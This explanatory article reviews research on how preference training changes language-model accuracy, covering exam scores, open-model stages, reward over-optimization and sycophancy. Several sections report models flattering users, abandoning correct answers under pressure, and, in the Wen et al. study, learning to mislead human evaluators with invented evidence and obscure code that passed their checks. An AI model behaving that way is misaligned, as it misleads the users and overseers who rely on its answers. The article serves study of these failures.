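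| Exam | Questions | Base model (%) | After RLHF (%) | Change (points) | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 | 8.6 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 | 12.3 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 | 9.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 | 10.8 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 | 9.9 |
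| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5 | 66.2 | −6.3 | 7.3 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3 | 76.7 | −6.6 | 10.3 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 | 7.0 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 | 10.2 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 | 9.5 |
| Medical self-assessment (MKSAP) | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 | 1.8 |

It is tempting to conclude that RLHF helped with chemistry and hurt economics. But the loss on AP Microeconomics amounts to four questions, 27 right answers against 23, and a different set of 30 questions could easily have produced another result. The standard error measures this uncertainty. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions is

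$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For AP Microeconomics, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.090 + 0.179)/30}$, or about 9.5 points. If the true accuracy hadn't changed, chance would still produce differences of up to two standard errors about 95% of the time, so a 15-point change on a 30-question exam could be luck. To detect a true change of three points on a single exam, OpenAI would have needed about 1,700 questions.

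None of the 28 changes reaches two standard errors, although one or two normally would by chance alone. The closest is the medical self-assessment, where the RLHF model got about 34 fewer questions right out of 1,080. The exam scores are therefore no evidence that RLHF improved some subjects and damaged others, but they don't rule it out either. Both models answered the same questions and probably tended to miss the same ones, which makes the true uncertainty smaller than the formula gives. A question-by-question comparison could therefore detect real changes that the percentages don't show.

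The average is more informative, because errors on different exams partly cancel. Its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a true loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 3. If every question is weighted equally instead of every exam, the RLHF model is behind by about 8 correct answers out of 3,338. A loss as large as InstructGPT's on reading and translation is very unlikely here, but a small one is possible.

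Even the largest loss, on AP Microeconomics, may have occurred because the RLHF model was tested without the exam's graphs. In OpenAI's check for leaked test questions, the RLHF model scored 90.0% on that exam, the same as the base model. That run probably used the version of GPT-4 that could process the graphs, since other scores from the same check match that version's results.

OpenAI's exam method also limits what the results can show. Each prompt began with solved problems from a similar exam, with an explanation for every answer, and the model wrote its own explanation before it chose a letter. This gave the base model a clear format to follow. Anthropic's large models also showed no change when they had worked examples. OpenAI's result therefore applies to the two models when they are prompted well, and a user who typed in only an exam question might have seen a large difference between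 them.

OpenAI did not compare the models on essays and other free-response questions, because its method for those questions probably favored the model that could follow instructions. It also disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4, so readers cannot tell which features of its RLHF kept the average steady. The training did raise the model's TruthfulQA score considerably, and it made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

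### Scores after each stage in open models

Open models allow a closer look because some developers release a copy of the model after every stage of training. Such openness was still unusual in November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena had released the data used to turn it into an assistant. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and released everything.

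The table gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training, in that order. PopQA consists of short factual questions and BigBenchHard of difficult reasoning tasks. MATH problems are harder than those in GSM8K. The AlpacaEval 2 score is a length-adjusted win rate.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 78.9 / 83.3 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 86.6 / 87.0 |
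| PopQA | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 48.6 / 46.3 / 46.5 | 55.7 / 55.4 / 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 55.7 / 67.9 / 67.6 | – |
| BigBenchHard | 69.7 / 68.7 / 69.0 | 82.6 / 84.8 / 85.0 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.6 |
| DROP | 61.3 / 62.5 / 62.6 | 77.2 / 74.1 / 74.3 | – |
| MATH | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 |
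| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 / 83.9 / 83.9 | 92.9 / 92.4 / 92.4 | 95.7 / 97.2 / 95.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |

Excluding win rate, the table has 22 comparisons of accuracy before and after DPO. Scores rose in 14, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 1. The largest loss was 3.5 points, on MATH for the largest model, and several gains exceeded 8 points. The 8-billion-parameter model also did well, although it is smaller than the Anthropic models that lost no accuracy, so a small model doesn't always become less accurate.

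The results also differ by skill. DPO never raised the score on PopQA, which depends on remembering facts, and lowered it by 2.3 points at 70 billion parameters. This resembles the exception Anthropic found for TriviaQA. The large gains were in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, where a model may well have the necessary knowledge and still answer badly.

Lambert and colleagues used most of these tests to help choose their data and looked for a mixture that kept all the skills strong, so the scores are not evidence that preference training is always harmless. The preference data also included tens of thousands of mathematics prompts, so the models were trained on the skill that improved most. InstructGPT's preference data, by contrast, rarely involved the skills that declined. The Tülu 3 results are good evidence that developers can avoid most losses when they look for them.

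The final stage mainly affected mathematics, which it trained directly. It raised the largest model's MATH score by 7.4 points, more than offsetting the loss under DPO. Comparing only the SFT model with the finished model would not have revealed that loss.

The Tülu 3 results begin after SFT, so they don't show what the models gained or lost during SFT. The institute's later release, *Olmo 3* (2025), includes results for the base model and for two kinds of assistant, Think and Instruct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 released versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Six skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code, so researchers can study that kind of training separately. Instruct's SFT starts from a model that has already had SFT for Think, so comparing the base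 model with Instruct also measures the effect of training on long reasoning.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

After DPO, the smallest Tülu 3 model's win rate nearly tripled, while its accuracy changed much less. A 2024 debate on the forum LessWrong was partly about how to describe a model like this, which is much more useful but only somewhat more accurate.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some methods for making AI behave well also make it more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which researchers developed as an alignment method. Every major company adopted it, including some with little apparent interest in alignment, because it made their models so much better at tasks and conversation. The post describes GPT-4 as both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, whereas an alignment tax would have made it less useful. Methods like this have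 a practical advantage because companies have a commercial reason to use them.

One commenter replied that "useful" and "aligned" are nearly the same measurement in this case, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. The commenter argued that if there were a real alignment tax, the base model would be hard to get work from but would sometimes show great skill given the right prompt, while the RLHF model would reliably produce beginner's work.

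OpenAI's exam comparison comes close to that test, because it gave the base model a carefully designed prompt. The base model matched the RLHF model, so those exams showed no sign of a hidden loss of accuracy from RLHF, or of a gain. If RLHF made GPT-4 far more useful, most of the improvement must be in things the exams did not measure, such as answering a plain question without examples.

Another commenter thought the gain might come from the criteria people use to compare answers. Without instructions, people will probably reward helpfulness as well as good conduct, and training on helpfulness alone might improve capability even more. The authors replied that improving capability is part of how RLHF works, not a side effect. The two sides hardly disagree about training aimed at helpfulness, since both expect it to make models more capable.

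A third objection was that alignment may leave a company with a less capable model than it could have had by spending the same money elsewhere, even if test scores rise. Average scores before and after training can't settle this, because they don't measure what the other spending would have achieved.

The most hostile commenter argued that RLHF hides a model's failures by training the model to avoid whatever people can recognize as bad. The authors agreed that RLHF was far from perfect, but thought it plainly false that RLHF had made current models less aligned.

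### Selecting among existing abilities

On the elicitation account, accuracy could rise without the model learning anything new, because training makes it more consistently use what it already knows. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and correct answers earn 0.2 more reward than wrong ones, ideal preference training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 3.2:1, which brings accuracy to 76%.

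In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the account the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for that later training. They trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, without any preference training. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the other 250.

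People compared answers from the resulting model, LIMA, with those from other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no difference in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. This suggests that a model can learn to behave like an assistant from few examples. However, Zhou and colleagues measured preferences, not accuracy, and the OpenAI models came from different base models. The experiment also doesn't show what preference training does to a model, because LIMA had none.

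Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing an assistant's word choices with those of its base model. They had the assistant, Llama-2-Chat, answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. The base model's first choice was the same 77.7% of the time, and the assistant's token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and differed less often later in the answer. In one example, the base model also chose the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua".

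This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base model only had to continue the assistant's text. In an answer of 100 tokens, about 22 would differ from the base model's first choice, and about 8 would fall outside its top three. Even one differing token can turn a right answer into a wrong one, for instance if it is the "not" in a sentence or a digit in a sum.

Lin and colleagues also tested URIAL, a method that uses a base model without further training and puts a general instruction and three example answers in front of each prompt. The examples acknowledge the question, give details in a list and end with a summary. On 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat two assistants, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT and RLHF. The criteria included factual accuracy, but also clarity, depth and how engaging the answer was.

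Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, objected that LIMA and URIAL show that simple methods work to a certain degree but don't establish how much of the training is superficial. They proposed a stricter test, in which only the model's last layer may change. Mathematical reasoning failed this test because changing only that layer did not produce good scores on GSM8K.

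Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that there is no reason to look only at the last layer. They defined the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$, for someone who already has a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

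$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. It might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the parameters, all of which count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that a base model makes many difficult tasks simple in this sense. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, whose lengths are upper limits on the minimum.

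The programs they found were short. Without them, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. A program that small can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all the ability must have been in the base model. As a check, they applied the same methods to an untrained network with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The best result was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the trained base model.

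Some of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis less well. The best GSM8K score they could get from the base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4%, while the finished assistant reached 82.8%. Either its later training added real ability, or the search missed better programs. The assistant had also trained on GSM8K's own practice problems, which could explain part of the gain. The researchers chose no cutoff for how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, which makes it useful as a scale but hard to refute.

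Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six base models and the assistants made from them with the judgments of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. When judging whether a statement was true, including statements containing "not", the probes were right nearly every time in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and later training fixed their answers, as the elicitation account predicts.

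But when the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, later training made their answers worse on average, even though the probes could still distinguish the texts. Sensitivity fell by 0.34 on a scale where zero means guessing. For an unbiased judge who starts at 50% correct, that would be a drop to about 43%. In the two models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage, the change happened during SFT, so preference training did not cause it. Simple word counts could also separate the German texts, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model understands who wrote them.

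A model can therefore keep its ability and still answer inaccurately. If people in the earlier example had preferred the wrong answer by the same 0.2 points of reward, the odds of a correct one would have fallen by a factor of 7.4 instead. The model would still be able to give the right answer, but would do so only about 5% of the time.

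## The view that preference training rewards pleasing answers over correct ones

People rarely choose an answer they know to be wrong, but they may well choose a wrong answer if they miss the error and it reads better than the correct one. On this view, such mistakes are the main reason preference training lowers accuracy. The model keeps its knowledge, but training makes it more likely to give answers that people like, including wrong ones.

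An illustrative calculation shows how careful people have to be. Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with a more pleasing wrong one. Those who spot the error never choose the wrong answer, and those who miss it choose the wrong answer 70% of the time. If raters spot a share $s$ of such errors, the wrong answer's win rate is

$$P = 0.7\,(1-s).$$

The wrong answer wins most comparisons if $s$, the share of errors that raters spot, is below $1 - 0.5/0.7$, or about 29%.

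Preference training can turn a narrow majority preference into a large change in behavior. If raters prefer the wrong answer in a fraction $P$ of comparisons, a reward model that matches their choices scores the wrong answer $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ points higher than the correct one. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{10}$. The table shows the result for a model that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time before training.

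| Errors spotted | Wrong answer's win rate | Its lead in reward | Wrong answers after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 | 96% |
| 20% | 56% | +0.24 | 55% |
| 30% | 49% | −0.04 | 7% |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 0.4% |

Preference training can almost eliminate a model's errors even when raters miss 60% of them, but it makes the model far worse when raters miss 90%. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, similarly notes that whether RLHF increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the bias in the preference comparisons.

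Real training is less extreme, partly because a reward model learns from many questions. It may therefore learn to penalize a kind of error that most raters catch, even where one rater missed it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same idealized case, with unlimited data and exact optimization, and attributes the problem to people's preferences rather than to the reward model's failure to learn them.

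### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bias in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict people's choices and was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

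Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and truthfulness conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. However, the researchers had used a reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096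 attempts, so the experiment shows how raters might cope with a very persuasive model. Ordinary answers would probably fool them less often.

The same study found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. In another test, all the assistants could identify who wrote 15 famous poems, but they often repeated the mistake when a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis.

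This doesn't show that preference training caused the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. The training then increased biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often.

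Agreement is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account in three sets of human comparisons. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The differences, in percentage points, varied with the kind of claim the user had made:

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
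|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. The two groups had opposite tendencies on invalid moral claims, so people do not share a single preference for flattery. Even a reasonable preference for agreement with valid claims could do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data might learn a general link between agreement and reward.

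### Over-optimization of the reward

The reward model adds its own errors, which grew during Bai and colleagues' training. Measuring such errors precisely would take a huge number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of answer quality. It had that model label 100,000 comparisons and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimized a language model's answers for a small reward model and scored them with the large one. The small model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline in true quality over-optimization.

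Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from its starting point. They tested two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. The true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

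Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, true reward would peak at 1.0 when the reward model was used to choose from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, true reward would fall to 0.66, even though the chosen answer would have a higher learned reward.

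Random noise in the reward model does not easily explain this reversal. If the learned reward were the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for high scores would bring smaller gains than expected, but the gains would not reverse. A reversal requires either unusual noise or systematic errors that the language model can exploit.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't produce a better model at the same distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. The language model's size had little effect on over-optimization.

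The same kind of curve appears in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning was a good fit for win rates judged by GPT-4.

However, Gao and colleagues' experiment used a model of human preferences as the true judge, rather than a measure of correctness. This model probably misses the same kinds of errors that people tend to miss. The experiment therefore measures the harm added by an imperfect reward model, but not any harm from the raters' own mistakes.

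### Longer answers

Reward models can give too much weight to features such as length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained versions of Llama-7B with RLHF on three kinds of data. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared answers within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on general questions, 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions.

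Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by other language models.

| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

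A reward based only on length did as well as one learned from preferences. On general questions, the model trained on this reward averaged 118 tokens and beat the SFT model. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens but did not beat it, so the judges weren't simply choosing longer text. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

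The reward model for general questions had learned little besides length. It predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, but after the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some changes to the reinforcement learning shortened answers with little loss in quality. Rescaling the rewards, for instance, cut the average answer to general questions from 230 to 128 tokens, and the resulting model still won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model.

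None of these experiments measured accuracy, and a longer answer can be more informative and entirely correct. But if most of the reward comes from length, training does little to reward accuracy.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the view more directly by measuring correctness and human approval separately. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students as evaluators and paid them more for correct judgments. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the programs on their own test cases.

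For the story questions, they tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that people had made in a pilot study. RLHF hardly improved correctness in any of the three cases, but it changed people's judgments considerably:

| Measure | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
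|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, evaluators rejected or were unsure about only 30% to 35% of the wrong story answers, whereas a coin toss would reject half. This is close to the 29% threshold in the calculation above, although the evaluators judged answers one at a time rather than in pairs.

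After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

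The story results have a serious problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models did not see the stories at all. Neither the model nor its reward had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could only make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

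Chandna and colleagues then provided the full stories, used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the improved model's remaining errors would still have fooled people. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the stories because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. They replied that those judges had other aids.

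The programming results are less compromised, but the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about training on questions that raters cannot check, where the reward may depend only on how persuasive an argument is.

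### Truthfulness after general preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness before and after training on general preferences. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used the preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied PPO and DPO separately to each resulting model.

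On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by an average of 25% in relative terms, so a model that started at 40% would end at 30%. Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the model had learned anything from rejected answers. The preferred answers came from another language model, and imitating that model's errors could have lowered accuracy even if people did not prefer pleasing falsehoods.

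The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 40% to above 80%, again mostly during SFT. Li and colleagues suggested sycophancy as the reason. But a general tendency to answer yes would produce the same rise, and would also explain why the models improved on a morality test where yes was always the right answer.

InstructGPT and Tülu 3 both became more truthful on TruthfulQA, so general preference training does not have to reduce truthfulness. The data and the starting model probably matter more than the decision to train on preferences.

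### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's stored memories about users also made the problem worse. The company had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback, and had described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

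OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and the small share of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when user trials look good.

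OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest case of a change in preference signals making a widely used model more sycophantic, although OpenAI could not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy, and the model's results on offline tests were normal, which suggests that a model can become much less honest with users while its measured ability hardly changes.

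### Sycophancy in models of 2026

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three open models. The table gives each model's sycophancy scores as a base model, after SFT, after preference training and at the end of training, in that order. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

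| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 65.9 / 53.4 / 48.0 / 42.6 | 78.4 / 60.5 / 63.8 / 67.9 | 59.0 / 50.9 / 45.1 / 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.4 / 91.8 / 91.8 / 91.7 | 71.6 / 79.6 / 81.8 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 84.8 / 92.0 / 93.5 |
| Flatters or validates when giving advice | 41.2 / 76.6 / 74.2 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 83.9 / 87.9 / 86.8 | 47.5 / 74.5 / 73.7 / 74.0 |

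Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The SFT models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training. The base models did worst on the first test, which matters most for accuracy. Preference training made two of the three models more likely to stand by a correct answer.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that preference training usually creates sycophancy. Human preferences could still contribute through SFT data, which can contain answers from assistants that have already had preference training. OpenAI describes its SFT examples as written by "humans or existing models". Yang and colleagues also studied particular training recipes, and the GPT-4o update shows that a different reward signal can have a much larger effect.

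A model may sometimes adopt a user's wrong claim simply because it appears in the prompt, rather than to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes testing for this by attributing the claim to someone other than the user, or by telling the model that the user will not see its answer. If neither change affects whether the model adopts the claim, a desire for approval is a poor explanation.

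Whatever the cause, the problem persists in newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. Results are hard to compare across studies because the amount of pressure varies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Philippe Laban and colleagues, ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" Other tests use several rounds of increasingly forceful objections.

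The best measurements for this view first establish what a model knows. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly even when the answer options are swapped. It then counts how many of those answers change when a user states a wrong opinion, a change that ignorance can't explain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes related evidence that activity in a model's late layers overrides facts the model has learned.

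### Better raters, rules and checkable rewards

Defenders of preference training can reply that the fault lies in the reward, which developers can improve. In the opening calculation, raising the share of errors that raters spot from 20% to 40% cuts the final rate of wrong answers from 55% to 0.4%. Expertise, more time and fact-checking tools could all help raters spot more errors.

Sharma and colleagues showed how much a better reward might reduce sycophancy. They sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then selected the best one. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic when Claude 2's reward model chose, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always favored the truth. A much simpler change, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored, also helped somewhat.

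The written rules given to an AI judge can make the model it trains more or less prone to inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model once with judges whose rules emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony, and once with judges whose rules played those values down. The first set of rules produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random had mixed effects. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford found that training for warmth can also increase sycophancy.

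Verifiable rewards avoid raters' errors. When Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a reward for correctness alone, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less than after training on the imperfect reward. But in the story task, the model's explanations became unconvincing because training did not reward good ones, so evaluators were often unsure even when the answer was right.

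Verifiable rewards also may not affect behavior outside the tasks they cover. During Olmo 3's last stage of training, which used verifiable rewards, the model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. It also became more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure in a test of mathematical and medical questions.

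## Does a lower score mean lost ability or a different way of answering?

After preference training, a model may hedge, decline to answer, explain at length or use another format. Each of these can lower its score under a strict scoring rule such as exact match, even though it may be as able to answer correctly as before.

A lower score can therefore mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that it answers differently. Five kinds of test help distinguish the two.

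| Test | Result that suggests a different way of answering | Result that suggests lost ability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add worked examples to the prompt | The score recovers | The loss remains | The examples may suit one model better than the other |
| Score meaning instead of exact text | Many "wrong" answers turn out to be right | The answers are wrong in substance | Graders make mistakes |
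| Sample many answers | The right answer still turns up | It almost never does | Guesses also succeed eventually |
| Retrain briefly on the old task | The score recovers on questions left out of the retraining | It recovers no faster than in a model that never had the ability | Retraining can teach the ability again |
| Probe internal states | A simple classifier can still read the answer from them | It no longer can | The model may be unable to use what the classifier finds |

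None of these is enough alone. For instance, worked examples recovered only part of the performance that InstructGPT lost with plain PPO. Some ability may have been gone, or the examples may not have fully changed how the model answered.

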